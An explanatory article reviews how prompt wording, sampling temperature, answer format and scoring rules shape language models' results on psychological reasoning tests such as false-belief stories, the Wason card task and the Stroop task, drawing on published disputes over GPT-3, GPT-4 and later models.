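# How prompt wording affects language models' results on psychological reasoning tests

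## Psychological tests and how they are put to a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Since 2020, researchers have given language models reasoning tests that psychologists wrote for people, including stories about mistaken beliefs, a logic puzzle with four cards, and questions about probability. Some studies report that a model passed and others that it failed, sometimes on nearly the same test. Many of these results change when a researcher rewords the test, adds an instruction, asks for answers in a different form, or scores them by a different rule. A model's *prompt* is all the text it receives before it answers. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answers or scores vary across prompts that ask for the same thing.

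Researchers study both whether language models fail these tests and what a failure means. Many of the best-known failures are from models released between 2020 and 2024, so a result is hard to interpret without the model's name and release date. A model may fail because it lacks the ability being tested or because of some other feature of the test. Psychologists call this the distinction between competence and performance.

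Language models now solve the classic stories about mistaken beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) worked mainly with a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024), and found internal components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the model read about out-of-date photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs. A correct answer about what a character believes can therefore rest, at least partly, on something more general than reasoning about minds, though the finding doesn't rule out additional processes specific to beliefs.

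### The tests

The *false-belief task* tests *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 to study children, as Keller and Eisenmann recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The child watches a character put an object in one place. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the child says where the character will look for it. The correct answer is the first place, because the character did not see the move. In a second form, a container has a misleading label. For example, a character named Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside. The correct answer is that Sam expects chocolate.

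Peter Wason devised the *Wason card task* in 1966. In one version, four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, blue and red. The test-taker must say which cards need to be turned over to test the rule that a card with an even number is blue on the other side. The answer is the 8 and the red card, because only an even number paired with a colour other than blue can break the rule. People find this version hard and do much better when the rule is a social rule they have to enforce.

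The *Linda problem* describes a woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. In the version that Rapaport (2007) reprints in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, respondents rank eight statements about Linda by probability. One says that she is a bank teller, and another that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, drew the correct answer from the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable. Yet Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents judged it more probable in one version of the experiment.

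The *cognitive reflection test*, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, consists of three short questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

In a *letter-string analogy*, the test-taker sees one string of letters change into another and has to apply the same change to a new string. For example, if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? The expected answer is ijl, which replaces the last letter with the next letter in the alphabet. But ijd also follows a rule (replace the last letter with d), so the correct answer depends partly on convention.

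A researcher can judge a model's answers on these tests by whether they are correct or by whether they resemble people's answers. Most adults pass a simple false-belief task, but most respondents in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment got the Linda problem wrong. A model that faithfully imitated people would get it wrong too, so the researcher has to say which standard a score uses.

### How a model produces an answer

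A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model generates text. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

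In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) measured how the prompt changes these probabilities in the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence in which Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, and the model had to name the contents. Kosinski collected 1,000 continuations for each version of the prompt. With no story before the sentence, 79.5 percent of the continuations were "money" and 12.9 percent were "gold". When the prompt included the story's opening sentence, which says that the bag holds popcorn, 98.8 percent were "popcorn". With the complete story, in which the bag has a misleading label and Sam does not look inside, every continuation was "chocolate". The model's answer in such a test is a distribution over continuations, and a single reply is one draw from it.

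*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top candidate has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 1, then, more than a third of draws would produce some other token, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text that determines the next one, so two replies that differ early in a single word can end in opposite conclusions.

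At temperature 0, the software typically picks the highest-scoring token every time, but Kosinski still saw slight variation between runs. Hydari and Iqbal list several possible causes, including small differences in numerical calculation and the way a company's servers group requests. Some recent models have no temperature setting. GPT-5 (2025), for example, replaced it with a setting for reasoning effort, as Barolo notes in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

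The prompt usually contains more than the question. Developers often put *system instructions* before the user's text to set the assistant's role and manner. The ChatGPT app adds its own, so typing a test question into the app gives the model a different prompt than sending the same question to it directly. A *few-shot prompt* includes worked examples of the task, and a *zero-shot prompt* has none.

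*Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. According to Barolo, it can help because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem with the computation for the one or two tokens of its answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use them to compute later tokens. Researchers first prompted models to do this by including examples with the reasoning spelled out or by adding a phrase such as "let's think step by step". Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to produce a chain of thought without being told to, largely by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

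### One prompt in pieces

In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested GPT-4 and three GPT-3.5 models on 16 short stories about what people believe. They gave the models each story in four versions, with or without two worked examples and with or without an instruction to think step by step.

| Piece | What it was in this test |
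|---|---|
| Instructions | "Read the scenario and answer the following question"; in two of the four versions also "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer begins |
| Story | Before a school dance Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows them and afterwards leaves them under Sarah's bed. |
| Question | Does Sarah assume, as she gets ready for the dance, that the shoes are still under her dress? |
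| Examples | None in two versions; in the other two, a pair of solved stories about a dish of lasagna that someone refills with spaghetti and about ice cream that melts overnight |
| Answer format | Free text of at most 150 tokens |
| Scoring rule | A person reads each answer and marks it correct or incorrect |

The story and the question together make up the *item*. The scoring rule isn't in the prompt, but it can change the result as much as anything that is. The correct answer here is yes, but Moghaddam and Honey also gave credit to replies that named the right reasoning as one possibility among several. They accepted a reply that said it was unclear what Sarah assumed because it depended on whether her sister had told her about the shoes, but not one that said it was unclear without such an explanation. A stricter marker could give the same replies a lower score.

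The researchers also made choices outside the prompt. They set the temperature to 0.4 and ran every prompt 20 times, starting afresh each time, so each accuracy figure is based on 320 answers.

Kosinski used a different answer format for much the same kind of test. There were hundreds of thousands of replies to mark, and open questions were impractical because a program would have to recognise both "popcorn" and "there is popcorn in the bag" as correct. Kosinski instead had the model complete a sentence about Sam's phone call, since the first word of the continuation was usually enough to mark the answer. This also changed the task, because the model had to continue a story in which Sam's belief shows only in what Sam tells a friend, without being asked what Sam believes.

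### Three ways to change a test

A *paraphrase* rewords an item without changing its meaning or correct answer. For example, a reworded item could say that Sarah left her heels beneath her gown before a trip to the shops, and the answer would still be yes. If a model reliably answers yes to one wording and no to the other, its answers are unstable, and a score from either wording alone would be misleading. The difference has to be reliable because two single replies can differ by chance even when the prompts are identical.

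Some rewordings that look harmless change a story's meaning. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) imagine a version of the popcorn story in which the bag is transparent and the text adds that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in it. This is trivially true of a closed plastic bag, but readers tend to assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so they may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

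An *altered item* changes a fact that matters, so the correct answer may change too. Suppose Sarah's sister phones to say where she left the shoes. The answer is now no, and a model that still says yes is wrong, although researchers want that consistency when an item is only paraphrased. This error may show that the model is following a familiar pattern (someone leaves, an object moves, and the person looks in the old place) without using the details of the story. Kosinski's test includes such checks. In some versions Sam looks inside the bag, the label is accurate, or a cousin tells Sam what the bag contains; in others, popcorn and chocolate change places. When Sam had looked inside, ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) continued with the correct answer, "popcorn", 88.5 percent of the time and with "chocolate" the other 11.5 percent.

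Altering a test story can introduce new difficulties. The transparent bag comes from a dispute that Tomer Ullman began in 2023 with a reply to Kosinski. GPT-3.5 (2022) solved the original story but predicted that Sam would believe the label on a bag she could see through. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation*, Hu, Ullman and a third co-author point out that a model could make this mistake because it does not connect transparency with seeing, or because the longer story is harder to process. People also do worse on such versions, though not as badly as the models did. A requirement that a test imposes in addition to the ability it is meant to measure is called an *auxiliary demand*.

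The third kind of change keeps the item's wording and alters the *instructions or format* around it. The four versions of the Sarah prompt differ only in this respect, and GPT-4's accuracy in spring 2023 ranged from nearly 80 percent to 100 percent across them, so the score depends on the procedure as well as on the model. The gap is also evidence against a complete lack of the ability, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the researcher added. A request to think step by step contains no information about beliefs, whereas both worked examples spell out that someone was absent or asleep, that something changed in the meantime and that the person therefore does not know. A model that improves after reading them may have had an ability that the question alone did not bring out, or it may have copied the pattern in the examples. To separate these possibilities, a researcher can keep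 the examples and change the item so that the pattern leads to the wrong answer, for instance by having the sister phone Sarah.

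## Failures reported from a single transcript

Much of the early case against language models' reasoning came from critics who gave a model a short puzzle and published its absurd reply. Such a transcript shows that the model can make the error under one set of conditions, but not how often it does, whether other instructions or settings would have prevented it, or how many transcripts the critic looked through before choosing that one.

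### GPT-3 and the dropped items

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had a poor grasp of reality. The article showed a handful of failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists the 157 runs behind the article, with every prompt, the settings, GPT-3's continuation and their verdict. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" replies, but warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless".

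The warning is needed because of how they chose their items. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so someone who had access ran the prompts for them. Before that, they tried their items in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. Whenever the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the item and kept no record of it. The 45 percent success rate therefore covers only items that the game's version of GPT-3 had already failed. Nobody can calculate the rate for all the items they thought of, because they could have dropped ten or several hundred.

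The pre-test also predicted GPT-3's later behavior poorly. If GPT-3 had behaved exactly as the game did, every recorded run would have failed, but nearly half succeeded.

Most prompts were run twice, once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 0.7 with some further settings, and the two runs often disagreed. One prompt describes a dining table that is wider than a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the host sawed the door in half. At 0.7, it wrote that the host had to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another story, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At temperature 0, GPT-3 sensibly wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, but at 0.7 it went off topic with a sentence about the Cremation Association of North America. The magazine article used the failed version of both stories.

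Running everything at temperature 0 would not have solved this. If a wrong token is only slightly more probable than the right one, every run at temperature 0 fails in the same way, even though many random samples would have been correct. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of such transcripts, reports that some of the GPT-3 errors people have shared arose this way.

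The prompts also contained no instructions. Most were story openings, with nothing to indicate that the continuation would count as an answer to a reasoning problem. In one, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold soup using eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, the diner has to ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. A blogger objected that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and that a strange opening calls for a strange continuation. The blogger also defended a continuation in which a brother looks alarmed at the narrator's drink. Marcus and Davis saw no reason for the alarm, but a longer story could supply one.

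That defence works for some of the 70 failures and not for others. One prompt says that at the time of your birth your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo. At temperature 0.7 GPT-3 continued that you were born in Tokyo, which is wrong in almost any story. (At temperature 0 it chose Barcelona.)

Readers can argue about these verdicts only because Marcus and Davis published everything, including runs they repeated because of typing errors. People who shared impressive GPT-3 transcripts often disclosed much less. According to the same online discussion, a user could undo a reply, try again, trim the end and post only the interesting result, so selective reporting can exaggerate a model's successes as easily as its failures.

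### "Yo be real"

GPT-3 also tended to answer nonsense questions as though they made sense. It may have failed to understand them, but the prompt could also explain its answers. If a prompt consists of questions and direct answers, with no sign that refusing is an option, the most likely continuation after a new question is another direct answer.

A user of the forum LessWrong, rictic, wrote a new prompt that told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened. The user reported that GPT-3 could often tell the two kinds of question apart with this prompt.

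Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To check, Davis wrote odd but meaningful questions. Davis also changed the prompt, adding "I don't know" as a third permitted reply and giving one worked example of each kind. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" both when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right.

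GPT-3's rejections don't seem to have come from Davis's changes to the prompt. Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact prompt, and GPT-3 still rejected the ones it had rejected before. It gave wrong answers to the questions it had previously answered with "I don't know".

Each version of the prompt therefore produced a different mix of errors. GPT-3 accepted nonsense questions when it had no way to refuse them, rejected some sensible questions when it did, and withheld answers to easy ones when the third reply was available. On a test with only nonsense questions, the "yo be real" prompt would have looked like a pure improvement. From a sample of about 25 questions, Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted them better than chance but not reliably.

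### Do newer models fix the failures?

In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that such failures usually disappear when a larger model comes out. He took nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2 (2019) in January 2020 and gave them to a recent version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. It also scored four and a half out of six on prompts from the *Technology Review* article.

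Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the wording. In one prompt, the speaker leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the text ends "My keys are now". GPT-3 put the keys in the speaker's purse. That is a reasonable continuation, since people seldom say where something is "now" unless it has moved. Alexander first reworded the prompt as a general statement about keys left in a bar, and GPT-3 wrote that they would be gone by the next morning. Alexander then used a question-and-answer format to ask where the keys were, and GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. This version of GPT-3 could therefore give the expected answer, but Alexander stopped rewording once it did, which is the same kind of selection as dropping items that a model gets right.

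In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus accepted that many of the examples no longer produced failures. He said the important question was whether general weaknesses, such as poor physical and social reasoning, remained, and he thought they did. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to the then-unreleased GPT-4, he and Davis would find many new failures within a day.

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) also reran their whole collection of 80 items on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 then publicly available. They counted 50 percent of the replies as successes, up from 45 percent in 2020. The replies were less bizarre and more on topic, but some had become worse. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-3 correctly counted seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

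Alexander could not have found such a reversal, because *My Bet* retested only prompts that an earlier model had failed. Davis and Marcus are right that this biases the comparison, and it does so even if the model has not improved. If a model has a random 50% chance of answering each item correctly, it will get about half of its failed items right when they are rerun.

The rerun by Davis and Marcus is also limited, because they took their items from a collection that excluded every question AI Dungeon had answered well. They also compared one run per item in 2022 with runs at two settings in 2020. The five-point rise could easily be due to chance, but it could also hide a larger improvement on the kinds of question they had dropped.

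After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a forum user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and reported 15 correct answers. This is strong evidence that those failures were not permanent, but it doesn't settle Marcus's bet, which was about new failures. The user had first told GPT-4 to complete each prompt briefly, so both the instructions and the model had changed since 2020.

### Training away the published items

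A model may answer a famous test question correctly because the question was in its training data, rather than because it reasons better. Developers can train a model on the exact questions an earlier one failed, or the questions can enter the data because people discuss them online. Researchers call the presence of a test or its answers in the training data *contamination*. When contamination fixes the publicised questions but not the underlying weakness, the failure has been *trained away*, and the model may still fail close variants. Marcus raised this possibility in the reply to Alexander, adding that outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI kept its training data secret.

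There is little evidence that this happened to Marcus's prompts. Alexander tried a similar item alongside each original and found no sign of it. The forum user who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the 15 prompts and GPT-4 did just as well, though that is a small check. Another participant in that discussion noted that the web pages in question mostly contained GPT-3's wrong continuations, and it is not obvious how a model would learn the right ones from them.

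A better check includes variants of each question from the start. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy questions in families of four, each built around one original question, and gave them to 18 models from leading developers. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four questions in a family right only 85.8 percent of the time.

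A model that answers 97 percent of questions correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would complete about 89 percent of the families (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the variants are harder than the originals. Kelly and colleagues did not set out to test whether developers had trained away well-known failures, but their results show how easily a critic can still find a failure to screenshot. Someone who asks one of these models a hundred such questions should expect two to four wrong answers.

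### "GPT-4 Can't Reason"

Arkoudas (2023) avoided existing test collections in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, partly because of contamination. The paper presents 21 problems, most of them new. Arkoudas altered the familiar ones, including the Wason card task, to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4 (2023) solved none of the 21, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

Arkoudas wanted to judge explanations as well as answers, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one problem, Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for a case in which P(x) implies Q(x), Q(a) is false and P(a) is true. No such case exists, because P(a) would make Q(a) true. GPT-4 gave even numbers for P, positive numbers for Q and −2 for a. It wrote that even numbers are not always positive, but still presented the example as valid.

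The request was worded as if a solution existed, much as the early GPT-3 prompts were worded as if every question had an answer. But Arkoudas later asked GPT-4 to prove either that such a case exists or that it does not, and GPT-4 again produced a faulty example. The wording of the first request can't explain this second error, because the later prompt allowed for there being no solution.

Most of the evidence in Arkoudas's paper consists of one printed conversation per problem. Arkoudas warned that GPT-4 might answer differently on another run, but added that the errors tended to be robust. Arkoudas did repeat at least one problem, which asks how many negation signs stand in front of a letter. The correct answer is 27, but GPT-4 answered 28 in the printed conversation and gave numbers as high as 54 in others.

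Readers soon tried the problems themselves. Hacker News user owenversteeg reported that the ordinary ChatGPT app answered five of them correctly with no special prompting. One of the five was whether Mable was alive at noon, given that her heart rate was measured at 9 a.m., her blood pressure was measured at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. that day. In the paper, GPT-4 had replied that it was impossible to say.

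Others in the same discussion had less success. One user asked about Mable through a different website and got another noncommittal answer. After the user added a system instruction describing a helpful assistant who is good at reasoning, GPT-4 replied that Mable was probably alive. Another user got a wrong answer to one of owenversteeg's five problems, which asks whether Boston is to the left or right of someone in South Dakota who is facing Texas.

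GPT-4 also failed the altered card task when owenversteeg tried it. Seven cards show 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30, and the rule is that if a card "is showing" a multiple of 4, the other side is yellow. The intended answer is the 16, the red card and the green card. As owenversteeg pointed out, "showing" can also refer only to the side facing up, in which case turning over the 16 is enough. Arkoudas's rewording may have made the item both harder to recognise and less clear.

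None of these single runs can settle the dispute. If GPT-4 answered the Mable question correctly 60 percent of the time, Arkoudas could easily have seen a failure and owenversteeg a success, and both transcripts would be genuine. They may also have used different models. The paper doesn't specify a version of GPT-4, and OpenAI changed the models in the ChatGPT app without renaming them, though it offered developers dated versions that stayed fixed.

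One participant ran a small series, asking GPT-4 ten times, in a fresh conversation each time, whether the number of negation signs was odd or even. Three replies gave the correct count of 27, and a fourth gave 25, which is wrong but also odd. GPT-4 evidently could not count the signs reliably, but a single run could have supported either side. The two sides disagree most over Arkoudas's word "utterly". One failure on each of 21 problems is not enough to justify that word, which repeated success on even a few of them would refute.

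### The Stroop reports of June 2026

In the *Stroop task*, a person sees colour words in coloured ink and has to name the ink's colour. This is harder when the word and the ink conflict, such as "red" printed in blue, because reading is automatic. The task measures control of attention more than reasoning. In June 2026, several outlets reported that leading AI models failed it.

The underlying study draws on much more evidence than a single transcript. Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed the models images of colour words in lists of different lengths, with ink colours that either matched or conflicted with the words. With conflicting colours, GPT-4o (2024) named 91 percent of the inks correctly in lists of five words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of forty, according to the press material in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. Claude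 3.5 Sonnet (2024) did better but still fell to 24 percent at forty words. People stay at around 95 percent even in very long tests.

Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives lower accuracy figures for lists of forty words: 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude. These may come from lists that mixed matching and conflicting colours, where accuracy was near zero. Dolan also reports nearly perfect accuracy in a control that replaced the words with rows of the letter X, so the models could see the colours and keep their place in the list.

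The headlines were misleading mainly about how recent the finding was. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) posted a first version of the work, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, in March 2025, at least 15 months before it made the news. The summary in Neuroscience News opens with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* explains that the team tested these models in a smaller follow-up in September 2025. The team found only slight improvement over the older models.

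GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode could do the task flawlessly by writing and running a program. Patel told Dolan that this avoids the test, as a person could by blurring their vision to keep from reading the words. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure whether a model can suppress reading. But it is a poor basis for a headline about what AI systems can't do, and Patel said, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task."

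Other teams varied the prompt. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a test with the question "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the ink colour or the colour the word names. Many models gave the latter. The ambiguity does not fully explain the errors, because one model explicitly told to ignore the word and name only the ink still answered just 31.1 percent correctly.

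*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports a related experiment that sets a word's usual meaning against a new one. Interference from the usual meaning was greater when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule of a game (averaging 3.15 on a logarithmic scale) than when the prompt presented it as part of a technical document (1.75).

The choice of model made a larger difference in *CogBattery* (2026), which gives many language models psychological tests as text. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the gap with people was only 8.9 percentage points, and only four of the nine showed this gap. Patel and colleagues attribute the failure to the transformer, the network design behind nearly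 all current language models. The smaller gap among larger models makes it doubtful that the design alone is responsible, although a text version of the task may be easier than an image of forty coloured words.

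## False-belief stories and small changes to them

In the first version of the false-belief study, posted in February 2023, Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 (November 2022) solved 90 percent of the tasks. In the final version, he reports that it solves 20 percent, which is below the average for three-year-old children. The model was the same, but Kosinski had revised the stories at reviewers' request and added control stories. Much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models is about how such changes affect scores.

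### Sixteen answers for one task

The final test has 40 tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, about when the models' training data ends, so that data is very unlikely to contain them word for word. Half of the tasks involve a container with a misleading label, like the popcorn bag. In the other half, a character moves something. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and John comes home wanting to play with the cat.

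Each task consists of eight stories, one of which is the false-belief story. Three others are *true-belief controls*, which remove the character's reason for being wrong, for instance by having Sam look inside the popcorn bag. In the cat task's three controls, John watches the move, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. The remaining four are reversed versions of these stories, with popcorn and chocolate (or basket and box) swapped. Every story comes with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task, and the whole test has 640 prompts.

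The extra stories are there to catch shortcuts. This is how four of them would do on the belief prompts of the popcorn task:

| Shortcut | Misleading label | Popcorn and chocolate swapped | Sam looks inside | Accurate label | Cousin tells Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "chocolate" | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Repeat the label | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
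| Assume that Sam is mistaken | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Name what is in the bag | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

The reversed stories also reveal answers based on general knowledge. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. In the reversed story, the fork starts in the bedroom, so the same guess would be wrong.

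A model could pass every item in the table by repeating the label unless the character looks inside or hears about the contents. This more elaborate rule comes close to what Kosinski wants to measure, but a model could follow it without understanding why looking matters. It would then answer incorrectly when a character learns the contents in some other way.

GPT-3.5 and a later version from March 2023 each solved eight of the 40 tasks. GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 30, or 75 percent. It solved 18 of the 20 container tasks but only 12 of the 20 in which something moves. Kosinski compares this with the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is loose and probably understates GPT-4's performance, since studies of children seldom require so many correct answers for one point.

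Such strict scoring also magnifies differences between models. If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability p¹⁶. A score of 20 percent then corresponds to p ≈ 0.90, and a score of 75 percent to p ≈ 0.98. These figures are rough because real errors probably cluster in the harder stories, but a model that solves few tasks may still answer most prompts correctly.

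GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 percent on the revised stories, then to 20 percent when true-belief controls were added. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent over both steps, which Kosinski takes as a sign that its answers are robust. GPT-3.5's low final score could come from scattered errors as well as from a faulty rule that the controls exposed, because the controls also make every task longer. If the 60 percent covers the false-belief story and its reversal, adding the controls raises the number of stories per task from two to eight, and a model that erred at random, equally often on every story, would drop to about 13 percent (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at which answers are wrong.

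### Ullman's eight alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two of the stories, the popcorn bag and the cat, in four ways each and tested GPT-3.5 (November 2022) on them. Only the first version of Kosinski's study was out at the time, and Kosinski's popcorn story then ended with one of two unfinished sentences. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. The other ending was less direct. It said that Sam is delighted to have found the bag and continued with "She loves eating", after which GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 82 percent.

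In the altered popcorn stories, the expected answer is popcorn, or at least not chocolate. In the altered cat stories, it is the cat's new place. The table gives the probability of the answer to the original story, which is wrong for the altered versions.

| Alteration | Old answer | "Believes" or "thinks" | "Loves eating" or "will look for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
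| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
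| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Each of the eight altered items changes a fact that matters, so a good reader should change the answer too. None is a paraphrase, though Ullman makes them sound like paraphrases by calling the changes trivial and, in one place, irrelevant. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its original answers, reacting too little to the changes in the prompt.

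The last column shows that the result also depends on which sentence the model completes. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed the "believes" sentence with "chocolate" almost every time, but after "She loves eating" the more likely completion was "popcorn", at 58 percent. The story and the model were the same, and both sentences depend on what Sam thinks is in the bag. A researcher who had used only the "She loves eating" sentence would have reported that GPT-3.5 usually took the bag's transparency into account.

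Ullman at first reported a failure for that ending too, but the paper now includes a correction. As far as Ullman could tell, the original prompt had two spaces instead of one before the sentence "Sam finds the bag". The extra space raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36 to 53 percent, making it the likelier answer. This is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the extra space doesn't change the story. The rise of 17 percentage points changed which answer was likelier because the two were already close, but a change of that size would not have reversed the 95 percent result for "believes".

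Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures can't show how often a model fails. Ullman argues that, when judging whether a model has an ability, revealing failures should count for more than a good average. Kosinski also incorporated some of the criticism into the final battery. One of its controls, in which a cousin tells Sam about the popcorn, is similar to Ullman's story about the friend. GPT-4 (June 2023) answered "popcorn" in that control 99.6 percent of the time.

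### The same alterations in more stories

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) gives a better answer to how often such failures happen. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's original stories wherever the changes fitted. One researcher wrote each new version and another checked it. The models answered multiple-choice questions at temperature 0, after one solved example from a different test.

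GPT-4 (March 2023) answered 97.5 percent of the belief questions correctly on the unaltered stories about moved objects. Its score fell to 83.3 percent when someone told the character about the move, 68.8 percent when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and zero when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

A model that guessed between two places would be right about half the time, so a score of 0 percent means that GPT-4's errors were systematic. The answer format could explain part of the low score, because models sometimes replied "none of the above" or "both". But the format lowered GPT-4's score only slightly on the original stories.

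An older model, text-davinci-002 (2022), did much better on these versions, scoring 66.7 percent for transparent containers and 71.4 percent for objects on top of them. It may have scored higher because the character in these altered stories knows where the object is, so a model that simply names the object's real location answers correctly. The same approach gives wrong answers on the original stories, on which the older models were weaker. GPT-4 had learned to separate the character's belief from the facts, but it also did so in the altered stories, where the two match. Its lower scores therefore don't necessarily show a decline in ability from one generation to the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may contribute to GPT-4's errors, because a cooperative reader assumes that every detail is there for a reason and gives a misleading label too much weight.

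The altered stories are one of six tests in the study, which covers 15 models. Results vary widely between tests. In one, the model reads about geometric shapes that move around like people and picks the likelier feeling or motive. The best model scored 96 percent. In another, the model must work out what follows from sentences such as "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen". No model beat the 63 percent scored by a program that always gives the most common answer. Models also failed to beat such a program on story-level scores in the faux pas test, in which a character says something tactless without realising it.

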